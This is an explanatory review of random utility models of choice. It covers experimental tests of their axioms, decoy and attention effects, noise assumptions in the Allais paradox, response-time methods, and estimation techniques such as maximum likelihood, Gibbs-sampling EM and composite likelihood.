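Falmagne's theorem applies only when the analyst knows the choice probabilities for every set. Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*, notes that the theorem's sums place no restriction on data that consist only of pairs. Pairs do face other limits. For example, the shares choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A can total at most 200%. An established test by Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye handles missing sets by searching for the mixture of rankings that comes closest to the data, but ten alternatives have 3,628,800 rankings, so the search soon becomes impractical. Turansick instead works with the theorem's inequalities, which number 5,120 for ten alternatives, and treats the terms for unobserved sets as unknowns to solve for.

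### Cycles from consistent rankings

Choices that fit a random utility model can still form majority cycles. Suppose a committee member draws one of three rankings with equal probability: Ana > Ben > Chloe, Ben > Chloe > Ana, or Chloe > Ana > Ben. Ana beats Ben in the first and third rankings, Ben beats Chloe in the first and second, and Chloe beats Ana in the second and third, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3. An analyst who asked the member to compare each pair many times and recorded only the more frequent answer would conclude that the member's preferences are cyclic, although every draw is a consistent ranking.

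*A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) gives the same example for a population with three equally common types of people, where it becomes Condorcet's voting paradox. The three probabilities add up to exactly 200%, the maximum under random utility, so an evenly balanced cycle can't be any stronger.

Models with independent normal or Gumbel noise cannot produce such a cycle. In these models, the noise in the difference between two utilities is symmetric, so the alternative with the higher mean utility wins more than half the time. Majority preferences therefore follow the order of the mean utilities and cannot cycle. An analyst who finds a majority cycle can reject the Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models, but not random utility in general.

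### Decoys

The best-known evidence against random utility is the decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982. Suppose Ana has more experience than Ben, and Ben has more technical skill. A third candidate, the decoy, has slightly less of both than Ana, but still has more experience than Ben. In many experiments, adding a decoy like this raises the share of people who choose the alternative it resembles, which here is Ana. That violates regularity, so no distribution over rankings can explain it.

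Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues called the effect "highly robust" in a 2006 survey. McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues note in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (2020) that it was the only evidence against regularity in that survey.

Two other well-known context effects are less of a problem for random utility models. In the similarity effect, a new alternative takes most of its support from the one it resembles, as the blue bus does from the red bus. In one version of the compromise effect, an alternative with middling attributes gains ground relative to each extreme when the other extreme becomes available. A random utility model can produce both patterns. To produce the compromise effect, half of a committee might rank the middling candidate first, while the other half ranks that candidate last and splits evenly between the extremes. The middling candidate then ties with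 either extreme in a two-way choice, but leads each of them by two to one in a three-way choice.

### How often people violate the inequalities

McCausland and colleagues tested all the Block–Marschak inequalities at once, whereas decoy experiments look for one kind of violation in conditions that favour it. They asked 141 people at the University of Missouri to choose among five lotteries, in which larger prizes had lower chances of winning. They adapted the lotteries from an experiment that Amos Tversky designed in 1969 to provoke circular choices. Each participant chose six times from each of the 26 subsets containing at least two lotteries. The researchers mixed these 156 choices with 40 others to make repeated questions harder to recognise, and at the end they played out one of the chosen lotteries for real money.

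Six choices from a set are too few to measure a choice probability precisely, so the researchers calculated Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability that a participant satisfies the inequalities given the data, divided by the prior probability. Because the inequalities are so restrictive, the prior probability was only about 6%, which limited the Bayes factor to about 17 even for a perfectly consistent participant. Evidence against random utility had no such limit.

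The data made random utility more probable for 115 of the 141 participants, but usually only slightly, with a Bayes factor below 2.7 for 93 of them. For 22 others, the data were mild or moderate evidence against it. The remaining four had Bayes factors below 1/50, which is strong evidence that no random utility model describes their choices. One person's answers are rarely conclusive, but many weak results in the same direction together provide stronger evidence. The combined data fit best if between 80% and 96% of participants satisfy random utility.

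The result is little help in determining whether people obey the full set of inequalities or only regularity, because the Bayes factors for the two were almost the same. It also comes from a single kind of choice, among lotteries with no obvious decoy.

The 2024 experiment covered far more kinds of choice. McCausland and colleagues surveyed 1,042 Canadian adults about 32 topics, including pizzas, paintings, holiday destinations, phone plans and the latitude of cities. Each topic had five alternatives, and about 40 people chose from each of the 26 subsets of two or more. Nobody saw more than one subset from the same topic, so participants could not remember an earlier answer and repeat it.

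For most subjects, the evidence either favoured random utility or was close to neutral. It was weak for any one subject but favourable overall, even though the researchers designed some questions to produce decoy and other context effects. However, with 40 people per set, each share has a standard error of up to eight percentage points, so a small decoy effect could easily go undetected.

This test is also easier for a population to pass than for an individual, because a population's Block–Marschak sums are averages of its members' sums. If every member satisfies the inequalities, so does the population. But the population can also satisfy them when some members don't, because other members' positive sums can offset the negative ones.

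Models with independent noise fit the same data much less well. If the noise is independent across alternatives, learning that Ana beat Ben suggests that Ana's draw was high, which makes her more likely to beat Chloe too. Her probability of beating both must therefore be at least the product of her probabilities of beating each. McCausland and colleagues found very strong evidence against a general version of this condition for three kinds of choice: the latitude of cities, one set of flight itineraries, and a choice between payoffs. For those choices, Plackett–Luce and the normal model with separate variances are wrong, although a random utility model with correlated noise may still be right.

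### Choosing from what one notices

Random utility models assume that people consider every alternative. *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens when considering alternatives takes effort. The researchers collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to solve a small mental task to understand each alternative, and the researchers used three levels of difficulty while keeping the choice set the same. Participants could also take a default option that was worse than the others but required no effort.

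When the researchers pooled all three difficulty levels, they rejected random utility. When they tested each level separately, they rejected it only at medium difficulty, the only level with a decoy effect. But the choices at high and low difficulty did not fit the same distribution of preferences. Since the alternatives had not changed, anyone fitting a random utility model to the high-difficulty choices would have mistaken the effects of effort for differences in taste.

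The logit attention model fitted better. It assigns each group of alternatives a weight, and the probability that a person considers exactly that group is its weight divided by the total weight of all available groups. The person then picks the best alternative in the group.

This can produce a decoy effect even when preferences are stable. Suppose a committee member prefers Ben to Ana and Ana to Chloe, and is equally likely to notice nobody, only Ana, only Ben, or both. The member picks Ana 25% of the time. Now Chloe applies, and her résumé is so similar to Ana's that the two together attract attention. If the member is four times as likely to notice just Ana and Chloe as to notice any one of the original combinations, and never notices Chloe otherwise, Ana's share rises to 5/8, or 62.5%.

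Aguiar and colleagues could not reject a model that combines logit attention with varied preferences at any level of difficulty. They also could not reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same across levels. These results don't confirm the model, because a more flexible model is harder to reject. If the model is right, limited attention may have led 24% of people to choose something other than their favourite at high difficulty, 17% at medium and 4% at low. An analyst can reduce this problem by making the alternatives easy to understand.

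### Random preferences or indifference?

People may also give different answers to the same question because they are indifferent between the alternatives. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) compared this explanation with random utility. The 308 subjects, in Britain and Germany, faced each of 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times. They could postpone a choice, but might be charged a small fee for doing so.

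To test for indifference, Dohmen and Gerasimou treated all the options a subject ever chose from a set as equally good and better than the rest of that set. They then checked whether a single ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all 75 of the subject's decisions. It could for 80 subjects (26%), 46 of whom needed at least one tie. Random utility requires that subjects satisfy regularity and never postpone a choice, and 68 subjects (22%) did both. Of these 68, 65 were also among the 80, so a fixed ranking with ties allowed could also explain the decisions of nearly everyone whose choices fit random utility.

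Dohmen and Gerasimou used response times to separate the two explanations. The 15 people who fit only the deterministic model took a median of 7.2 seconds per decision, compared with 8.6 seconds for the 65 who fit both models. They classified 40 of the 65 as more likely deterministic and 25 as more likely random, using the typical speed of the 15 as a cutoff. This division is tentative because people also differ in speed for reasons unrelated to their preferences.

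The two tests treat chance differently, which may explain why the 22% is so far from the 80% to 96% from Missouri. The 2025 test compares observed frequencies without allowing for sampling error. Suppose someone's true probability of choosing a lottery is 50% from a pair and 40% from a set of three. If they choose five times from each, they will pick the lottery more often from the larger set about 26% of the time, which looks like a violation of regularity. Over many such comparisons, most people whose preferences really are random would fail the test.

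The subjects also became more consistent with practice, although they received no feedback. A strict ranking explained all 15 choices for 34% of subjects in the first round and 57.5% in the last, and the average decision time fell from 21 seconds to 8. Some of the noise in a short questionnaire may therefore come from people still working out what they want, which a model with a fixed amount of noise would not capture.

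### Different preferences, same choices

Even when choices satisfy every inequality, they may not reveal how common each ranking is. With three alternatives they do, because each ranking's probability is a difference between two choice probabilities, as with Chloe, Ana, Ben above. With four alternatives this breaks down. Consider two staffs, each made up of two equal camps:

| | First half | Second half |
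|---|---|---|
| Staff 1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe, David | Ben, Ana, David, Chloe |
| Staff 2 | Ana, Ben, David, Chloe | Ben, Ana, Chloe, David |

In both staffs, Ana and Ben split the vote evenly whenever both are available. If only one of them is available, that candidate wins unanimously. If neither is, Chloe and David split the vote evenly. The two staffs therefore have the same choice probabilities for every set of candidates, and no amount of data on those probabilities will distinguish them. The difference matters if Ana gets the job and the committee wants a deputy who will please Ben's supporters, who prefer David in the first staff and Chloe in the second. The analyst can learn which they prefer by asking each person for a full ranking, or by asking each person to choose both between Ana and Ben and between Chloe and David.

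The other remedy is to restrict which preferences the model allows. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) reviews such results, including some for cases where the alternatives have a natural order and preferences vary along it in a regular way. The best-known result concerns lotteries. Under expected utility, a person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if every preference in the population has this form, the choice probabilities determine the distribution of preferences uniquely.

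A case with three prizes shows why. Let €0 have utility 0 and €20 have utility 1, so that people differ only in the utility $u$ of €10. Each person chooses between €10 for certain and a lottery that pays €20 with probability $t$ and otherwise nothing. A person takes the lottery if $t$ is greater than $u$. The share of people who take it at each value of $t$ is therefore the share with $u$ below $t$, so varying $t$ reveals the whole distribution of $u$. With more prizes, comparisons between suitable lotteries give the distribution of every weighted sum of the unknown utilities. Together, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities, by a theorem of Harald Cramér and Herman Wold.

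Many people's choices depart from expected utility, so Lin asked whether the result also holds under more general theories. It holds for Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which adds to expected utility one parameter for how heavily people count prizes that are better than the lottery's overall value. It fails for betweenness preferences, a broader class that includes disappointment aversion. Under weighted expected utility, which gives each prize a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. A model with only a few parameters per person may therefore not have a unique solution.

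### The Allais paradox depends on the noise

Assumptions about noise can also determine whether a theory of preferences appears wrong. In one example, people choose between €3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of €4,000, then between a 25% chance of €3,000 and a 20% chance of €4,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under expected utility, anyone who takes the certain €3,000 should also take the 25% chance of €3,000. But many people switch to the €4,000 lottery in the second choice. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

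The usual test for a common ratio effect checks whether the same share of people choose the €3,000 option in both pairs. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) examine how the result depends on where the noise enters. Suppose the expected utility of the certain €3,000 is one unit higher than that of the alternative. The second pair divides the probabilities by four, which shrinks the gap to a quarter of a unit. If each lottery's utility has independent standard Gumbel noise, 73% of people choose the €3,000 option in the first pair but only 56% do in the second. This looks like a common ratio effect, even though the mean utilities follow expected utility.

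If the noise instead affects the utility of the *prizes*, each draw is an ordinary expected utility preference. Dividing the probabilities by four then shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two options without changing its sign. The share of choices going to each option therefore stays the same, and the usual test is fair.

In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues responded to the bias by asking people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can distort valuations too. If the noise on each lottery is independent, among other assumptions, expected utility is compatible with a very wide range of average valuations.

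They recommend checking only whether the majority changes sides. In the example, 73% and 56% are both above half, so this test correctly finds no violation. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% showed a common ratio effect by this standard and 7% showed the reverse. In the 2024 data, however, each occurred 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference partly to the choice of prizes and probabilities, because older studies concentrated on a narrow range where the effect is strong. So noise alone doesn't explain the effect, but it is less general than the older experiments suggested.

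### When the more frequent choice is not the preferred one

The majority test assumes that people prefer whatever they choose more than half the time. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, warn that this assumption can be wrong when both preferences and responses are noisy. A person whose underlying preference is for the highest average payoff can then appear systematically cautious or reckless.

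*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces the problem to asymmetric noise. In the cyclic example above, suppose the first candidate in each ranking has a utility of 2, the second 1 and the third 0. Ana then beats Ben by one point in two rankings and loses by two in the third, so she wins two-thirds of the time even though their mean utilities are equal. If her loss were any larger, Ben would have the higher mean utility while still losing most comparisons. Without assumptions about the noise, we cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which alternative has the higher mean utility.

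Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one alternative is much better than the other. Let $p$ be the share of answers that favour Ana, and let $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ be the shares of Ana answers and Ben answers that arrive within time $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that Ana's mean utility is at least as high as Ben's if, for every $t$,

$$(1-p)\,F_B(t) \le p\,F_A(t).$$

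In other words, if we count the answers as they come in, starting a clock at zero for each question, Ben must never be ahead at any time limit. The proof uses the difference $D$ between Ana's drawn utility and Ben's. The answers that arrive within a given time are those in which the gap exceeds some size $d$, so the condition means that Ana wins by more than $d$ at least as often as Ben does. The mean of $D$ is

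$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D > d) - P(D < -d)\big]\,\mathrm{d}d,$$

which cannot be negative if the bracket never is. In the cyclic example, Ben's wins are the lopsided ones and therefore the quickest. He leads the early count, the condition fails, and the analyst rightly draws no conclusion.

If the noise in $D$ is symmetric, the more frequent choice has the higher mean utility, and response times can rank alternatives that nobody has compared directly. Suppose people choose Ana over Ben 80% of the time. Ben wins 20% of draws, so by symmetry Ana wins another 20% by more than twice her average lead in utility. These are the fastest quarter of the Ana answers, so the time that separates them from the rest corresponds to twice her average lead. If the corresponding time for Ana against Chloe is longer, Ana's average lead over Chloe is smaller, so Chloe has a higher mean utility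 than Ben.

The method works only if people reliably choose faster when their preference is stronger. A quick slip of the hand would look like a strong preference. Pooling early answers with late ones could also mislead if people speed up with practice, as they did in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the method still works when response times vary for other reasons, provided that the extra variation comes from an independent source and doesn't systematically reverse the link between speed and preference.

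Response times also make majority cycles more informative. If Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Chloe and Chloe beats Ana, random utility may still hold. But if all three results also pass a strict version of the response-time test, each winner must have a higher mean utility than the loser, which is impossible in a cycle. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) applied a method based on choice frequencies and response times to two datasets and found that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflected circular preferences, which no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain.

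## Estimating a model from choices and rankings

In practice, an analyst sees people's answers but not the mean utilities behind them. The usual way to work backwards is maximum likelihood. For any proposed list of mean utilities $\theta$, a random utility model gives each answer a probability. If the answers come from separate draws, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of these probabilities. This product, as a function of $\theta$, is the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ that makes it largest. Analysts usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

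$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \ln P(\text{answer } i \mid \theta)$$

The answers can be pairwise comparisons, choices from larger sets, or full rankings.

### Eight out of ten

Suppose a committee member compares Ana and Ben ten times, with a new draw each time, and chooses Ana eight times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference $d = \theta_A - \theta_B$ matters. If $p$ is the probability of choosing Ana, the log-likelihood is

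$$\ell(d) = 8 \ln p + 2 \ln (1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

It is largest when $p$ is 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the estimate of $d$ is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Ten answers leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error is about 0.79, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 2.94. The member might be indifferent on average, although the answers would then be about a seventh as probable as they are under the estimate.

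If the member chooses Ana all ten times, the log-likelihood is $10 \ln p$, which keeps rising as $d$ grows. No finite value of $d$ maximizes it, so the estimate is infinite. An infinite $d$ would mean that the member will never choose Ben, which ten answers cannot establish.

The analyst can solve this problem with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of $d$ are plausible before anyone answers. The estimate is then the value of $d$ that maximizes the likelihood times the prior. If the prior is the standard logistic distribution, this is equivalent to adding two imaginary answers, one for each candidate. A result of 10 out of 10 becomes 11 out of 12, and the estimate is ln 11, or 2.40. A result of 8 out of 10 becomes 9 out of 12, and the estimate falls from 1.39 to 1.10.

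If Ana were chosen 800 times out of 1,000, the same prior would barely change the estimate. But when the answers are unanimous, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A weaker prior, worth half an answer for each candidate, would raise the estimate for ten choices out of ten from 2.40 to 3.04. Azari Soufiani and colleagues note that their estimation method can include a prior, but consider one "hard to motivate" in many social choice problems. Voters could reasonably object if the outcome of an election depended on what the analyst expected beforehand.

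### When the likelihood has a single peak

With two candidates, an analyst can plot the likelihood and find its highest point. With ten, there are nine differences to estimate, and a computer has to search by moving uphill from a starting guess. If the likelihood has several peaks, the search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the noise has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. The log-likelihood is then concave in the mean utilities, so any peak the search reaches is as high as any other. The proof starts from the fact that a ranking is a set of inequalities. The ranking Ana, Ben, Chloe occurs when

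$$\theta_A + \varepsilon_A - \theta_B - \varepsilon_B \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \theta_B + \varepsilon_B - \theta_C - \varepsilon_C \ge 0.$$

Both left-hand sides are linear in the means and the noise. If the noise is log-concave, a theorem by András Prékopa implies that the log-probability that all such inequalities hold is concave in the means. The log-likelihood is a sum of these log-probabilities, so it is also concave in the means.

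The result requires the analyst to fix the shape of the noise in advance, but the shape may differ between alternatives. It therefore covers normal noise with a different known variance for each alternative, and also ballots on which voters rank their favourites and leave the rest unordered.

Normal noise is log-concave because the logarithm of its density is a downward parabola. For Gumbel noise the logarithm is $-x - e^{-x}$, which also bends downwards everywhere. For Laplace noise it is two straight lines that meet at a peak. Cauchy noise is not log-concave, although the paper lists it as such. The logarithm of its density is $-\ln(1+x^2)$ plus a constant, which bends upwards wherever $|x| > 1$.

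Cauchy noise has very heavy tails, so huge upsets are fairly common and the likelihood can have several peaks. Suppose many earlier answers have placed Ana 20 units above Chloe. Ben then beats Ana once and loses to Chloe once. With normal noise of equal variance, the best estimate puts Ben halfway between them, which makes both results moderately surprising. With standard Cauchy noise, the likelihood has two equally high peaks, one with Ben about 4 units below Chloe and the other about 4 units above Ana. At each peak, one result is likely and the other is a rare upset, and the answers are almost six times as probable as at the halfway point.

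### When the estimates are finite

Estimates can be infinite even when the log-likelihood is concave, as happens when one alternative is chosen ten times out of ten. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also found that, if the analyst fixes one alternative's utility at zero, the estimates stay bounded exactly when every division of the alternatives into two groups leaves each group with an alternative that at least one person ranked above a member of the other group. Lester Ford had proved this for the Plackett–Luce model in 1957, and the 2012 paper extended it to other noise distributions.

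We can check the condition by drawing an arrow from each alternative to every alternative it has beaten at least once. The estimates are finite if we can get from any alternative to any other by following arrows. Suppose two committee members submit the rankings Ana, Ben, Chloe and Ben, Ana, Chloe. Nobody has ranked Chloe above anyone, so lowering her utility always makes the data more probable, and her estimate is minus infinity. If a third member submits Ana, Chloe, Ben, all the estimates become finite. Chloe has now beaten Ben, and Ben has beaten Ana, so there is a path from Chloe to Ana even though nobody ranked Chloe above her.

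One observed win limits how far the winner's estimated utility can be below the loser's. If the gap were too large, that win would be so improbable that setting all the utilities equal would fit the data better. A path of arrows combines several such limits.

This condition is easy to meet with a large electorate but hard to meet with a small committee. It fails if every member ranks the same candidate first, however much they disagree about the others. The ranking of the others may still be usable, but the analyst needs a prior to estimate how far ahead the favourite is.

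### Drawing the hidden utilities

The Plackett–Luce formula gives the likelihood directly. With normal noise, the probability of one ranking of ten alternatives is a tenfold integral, and the analyst must compute such an integral for every ranking in the data at every step of the search for the best-fitting parameters.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues avoid these integrals by treating the drawn utilities as missing data. If the analyst could see the utilities that each voter drew, the best estimate of Ana's mean utility would simply be the average of her drawn utilities. The analyst sees only the rankings, but can fill in plausible utilities, average them, and use the averages to fill in better ones. This is a version of the expectation–maximisation algorithm, a general method for estimating models with hidden variables. With normal noise of fixed variance, it works as follows:

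1. Start with a guess for every mean utility.
2. For each voter, choose utilities in the same order as the voter's ranking. Pick one alternative at random and redraw its utility from its normal distribution, keeping only the part of the distribution between the utilities of the alternatives ranked just above and just below it. Repeat this many times and record the results. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling.
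3. Average the recorded utilities of each alternative over all the draws and all the voters.
4. Use these averages as the new mean utilities, and return to step 2.

The case of Ana and Ben is simple enough to calculate without random sampling. Suppose again that Ana wins eight times out of ten, but with normal noise of variance 1. We start with both means at zero. Under that guess, the winner's utility is 0.56 on average and the loser's is −0.56. Ana won 80% of the comparisons, so her new mean is 0.8 × 0.56 − 0.2 × 0.56, or about 0.34, and Ben's is −0.34, a difference of 0.68. The next two rounds raise the difference to 0.95 and 1.07, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.19, where the Thurstone–Mosteller model predicts that Ana wins 80% of the time.

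Random sampling adds error to each round, which the analyst can reduce by taking more samples. If only the final ranking matters, the error just needs to be much smaller than the gaps between the means. In tests on artificial data with five or ten alternatives, three rounds with 4,000 samples were usually enough to recover the order.

The algorithm is slow, however. For election data, 100 rounds took 13.3 seconds per voter on a 2012 desktop computer. At that rate, 5,000 voters would take more than 18 hours.

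### Normal noise against Plackett–Luce

Azari Soufiani and colleagues used this algorithm when they compared the normal model with Plackett–Luce on small samples of sushi rankings, and they ran the same test on ballots from a public election. Because the normal model's separate variances give it more freedom to fit the sample, they also used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise extra parameters.

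The table shows the normal model's score minus Plackett–Luce's, with standard deviations in brackets. The normal model does better where the difference is positive in the two log-likelihood rows or negative in the other two.

| Measure | Sushi, 10 rankings | Election, 10 rankings | Sushi, 50 rankings | Election, 50 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, same rankings | 8.8 (4.2) | 9.4 (10.6) | 22.6 (6.3) | 44.8 (15.8) |
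| Log-likelihood, 100 other rankings | −56.1 (89.5) | 91.3 (103.8) | 40.1 (5.1) | 87.4 (30.5) |
| AIC | −7.6 (8.4) | −8.8 (21.2) | −35.2 (12.6) | −79.6 (31.6) |
| BIC | 5.4 (8.4) | 4.2 (21.2) | −6.1 (12.6) | −50.5 (31.6) |

With 10 rankings, the researchers found no statistically significant difference on any measure. With 50, the normal model was significantly better on AIC and both log-likelihoods for both datasets. A typical new sushi ranking was about 1.5 times as probable under the normal model, and a typical new ballot about 2.4 times. The researchers did not claim a significant difference on BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC, and on the sushi data the BIC difference is half its standard deviation.

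The AIC figures also seem to penalize the normal model too little. The BIC figures imply that it had ten extra parameters. AIC normally adds 20 points for these, but the published figures add only 10. With the full penalty, Plackett–Luce would have a slightly better AIC for samples of 10, and the normal model would still have the better AIC for samples of 50.

Estimating the variances also removes the guarantee that the likelihood has a single peak, because the concavity theorem applies only when the variances are fixed. The algorithm may therefore stop at an inferior estimate for the model that performed best in this comparison.

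Later results were more mixed. In *Revisiting Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani (2014) again found that the normal model gave new sushi rankings a higher average log-likelihood than Plackett–Luce (−13.96 against −14.37), but Plackett–Luce did better on election ballots (−5.98 against −7.66). When the test was how well each model reproduced the share of people who preferred one alternative to another, Plackett–Luce did better on the sushi data and the normal model did better on the ballots. This sushi result conflicts with that of Mao and colleagues, who found that the normal model fitted these shares better. On a third dataset, of 36 NASCAR races, the estimates for the normal model with fitted variances did not converge. Because the better model can depend on the measure, an analyst should test both on the kind of prediction that the decision requires.

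### Breaking rankings into pairs

Normal noise is difficult only for long rankings. For a pair, the Thurstone–Mosteller formula gives the probability immediately. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, use this to avoid the integrals altogether. They break each ranking into pairwise comparisons and then treat the comparisons as if they were separate answers. Ana, Ben, Chloe becomes "Ana over Ben", "Ana over Chloe" and "Ben over Chloe". If $n_{jk}$ is the number of rankings that place $j$ above $k$, the analyst maximises

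$$\ell_c(\theta) = \sum_{j \ne k} n_{jk} \ln P(j \succ k \mid \theta).$$

This is called a composite log-likelihood because it combines the probabilities of parts of the data instead of the probability of the whole. Zhao and Xia also let the analyst weight some pairs more than others. They show that for Plackett–Luce and normal noise with fixed variances, the composite likelihood has at most one peak if the comparisons connect all the alternatives. The arrow test still determines whether the estimates are finite.

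Counting only some of the pairs saves time when there are many alternatives, but it can bias the estimates. Suppose 105 rankings match the Plackett–Luce model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe as closely as possible. We can count either all the pairs or only the pairs of candidates ranked next to each other.

| Pair | True odds | Odds from all pairs | Odds from neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
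| Ana over Ben | 2 | 70 to 35, or 2 | 50 to 29, or 1.72 |
| Ana over Chloe | 4 | 84 to 21, or 4 | 44 to 16, or 2.75 |
| Ben over Chloe | 2 | 70 to 35, or 2 | 46 to 25, or 1.84 |

Candidates ranked next to each other tend to have similar drawn utilities, so counting only adjacent pairs makes the candidates look more evenly matched than they are. More rankings would not correct this, because the proportions would stay the same.

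Under the Plackett–Luce model, the analyst can estimate utilities without using every pair in a ranking. It is enough to compare the first choice with everything below it, or to do the same for any other position. Zhao and Xia prove that the estimates converge to the true utilities as the number of rankings grows only if they use these comparisons or combinations of them. For normal noise with equal variances, the analyst must use every pair of positions and weight them equally.

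### What breaking costs

Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If Ana beats Ben and Ben beats Chloe, Ana must also beat Chloe, so comparing Ana and Chloe adds no information, yet the composite likelihood counts it as a new answer. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that the estimates still converge to the right values under suitable conditions on which alternatives are compared with each other. When everyone ranks the same alternatives, the method in effect chooses utilities so that each alternative's expected position in the ranking equals its average observed position.

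The composite likelihood is somewhat less precise than the full likelihood. For Plackett–Luce with equally good alternatives, we can calculate the loss exactly for large samples. With three alternatives, the composite likelihood needs about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision. With ten, it needs about 15% more. Using only each person's first choice from the ten would require almost eight times as many people as using the full likelihood on their complete rankings.

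A bigger danger is overstating the precision of the estimates. One ranking of ten alternatives produces 45 pairs, and an analyst who treats them as independent answers will report standard errors about half the correct size. Zhao and Xia give a formula that corrects for the dependence.

Even for Plackett–Luce, standard errors can be impractical to compute with the full likelihood. The utilities are easy to estimate, but Han and Xu's formula for their standard errors adds up terms for every possible order. A race with 14 horses has about 87 billion orders, so Han and Xu did not use the full likelihood for their racing data.

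Experiments on artificial data show the same trade-off. For Plackett–Luce with ten alternatives and many rankings, Zhao and Xia found that a full-likelihood method was the most accurate and the slowest. Simple breaking was the fastest and least accurate, and a version that gave more weight to closely matched pairs was in between. For normal noise, their method was faster and more accurate than an earlier one that also used pairs, but they did not compare it with the full likelihood.

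Azari Soufiani had compared the Monte Carlo algorithm with that earlier kind of method, which breaks rankings into pairs and looks for utilities whose predicted shares match the observed ones. With five alternatives and 200 rankings, the Monte Carlo algorithm took about 17 minutes longer, and its estimated order was no closer to the truth and usually slightly further from it. This is surprising because the Monte Carlo algorithm uses the full likelihood, which draws on more of the information in the data. Its sampling error may have cancelled out that advantage, and the test measured only whether the order was right, not the distances between alternatives. Keeping only the pairs that involved someone's top three choices was clearly worse than using all pairs with 150 or 200 rankings, as the theory predicts for normal noise.

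These guarantees assume that the model is correct. If it isn't, the full-likelihood and composite-likelihood estimates can converge to different utilities, because the two methods use different criteria for the best approximation. Azari Soufiani suspected that this happened when Plackett–Luce was fitted to the sushi data, where the estimates from pairs approached the full-likelihood estimates more slowly than on artificial data.

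### Estimating a distribution over rankings

All these methods require the analyst to choose a noise distribution. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability of each ranking directly. It starts from the general random utility model, which is hard to estimate because there are so many possible rankings. The 18 cameras in one of the paper's datasets can be ranked in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, far more than any set of choices could distinguish.

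Ghaderi and colleagues use the attributes of the alternatives to narrow down the possibilities. Many utility functions over attributes such as price and quality produce the same ranking. The model scores each utility function by how well it explains the observed choices under the logit formula, and then takes a weighted average of the scores of all the functions that produce a given ranking. If this average is $\phi_P$ for ranking $P$, the probability of the ranking is

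$$\mu(P) = \frac{e^{\sigma \phi_P}}{\sum_{Q} e^{\sigma \phi_Q}}.$$

When $\sigma$ is zero, all rankings are equally likely. As $\sigma$ grows, the probability concentrates on the rankings that explain the choices best.

The estimation has two stages. In the first stage, a computer samples utility functions for each ranking and uses their plain average score as the lower limit for $\phi_P$ and their best score as the upper limit. It then finds the $\sigma$ and the $\phi_P$ within these limits that best fit the choices. In the second stage, it works out how much weight each utility function must have to produce this $\phi_P$, which gives a distribution over attribute weights as well as over rankings. To keep the calculation manageable, Ghaderi and colleagues use only a small set of rankings, only the top few places in each, or both.

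The researchers tested the model on 1,915 choices from an earlier experiment. Each choice was from one of 30 sets of three hypothetical cameras that differed in picture quality and zoom, and some sets included a decoy. The researchers fitted several versions of the model to 12 or 24 of the sets and predicted choices from the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. The benchmark was multinomial logit, which applies the Plackett–Luce choice formula to measured attributes and assumes that everyone has the same tastes.

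With 24 training sets, logit predicted 44% of the new choices correctly, and the versions of the new model predicted 49% to 63% correctly. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.35 for logit and 0.19 to 0.21 for the new model. With 12 training sets, the best version of the new model predicted 62% of choices correctly, compared with 42% for logit.

The advantage may be due as much to a weak benchmark as to the new model. Suppose the error is averaged over the three cameras in each set. Giving every camera a probability of one third would produce an average error of 0.35 only if the most popular camera took about 86% of the choices in a typical set. Ghaderi and colleagues also did not compare their model with mixed logit, which allows tastes to vary.

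The results on artificial data were less impressive. Ghaderi and colleagues simulated people who compare alternatives on one attribute at a time, in an order that varies from choice to choice. Every version of the new model predicted choice probabilities for new sets with a smaller average error than logit. But some versions predicted fewer individual choices correctly than logit, and many of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero.

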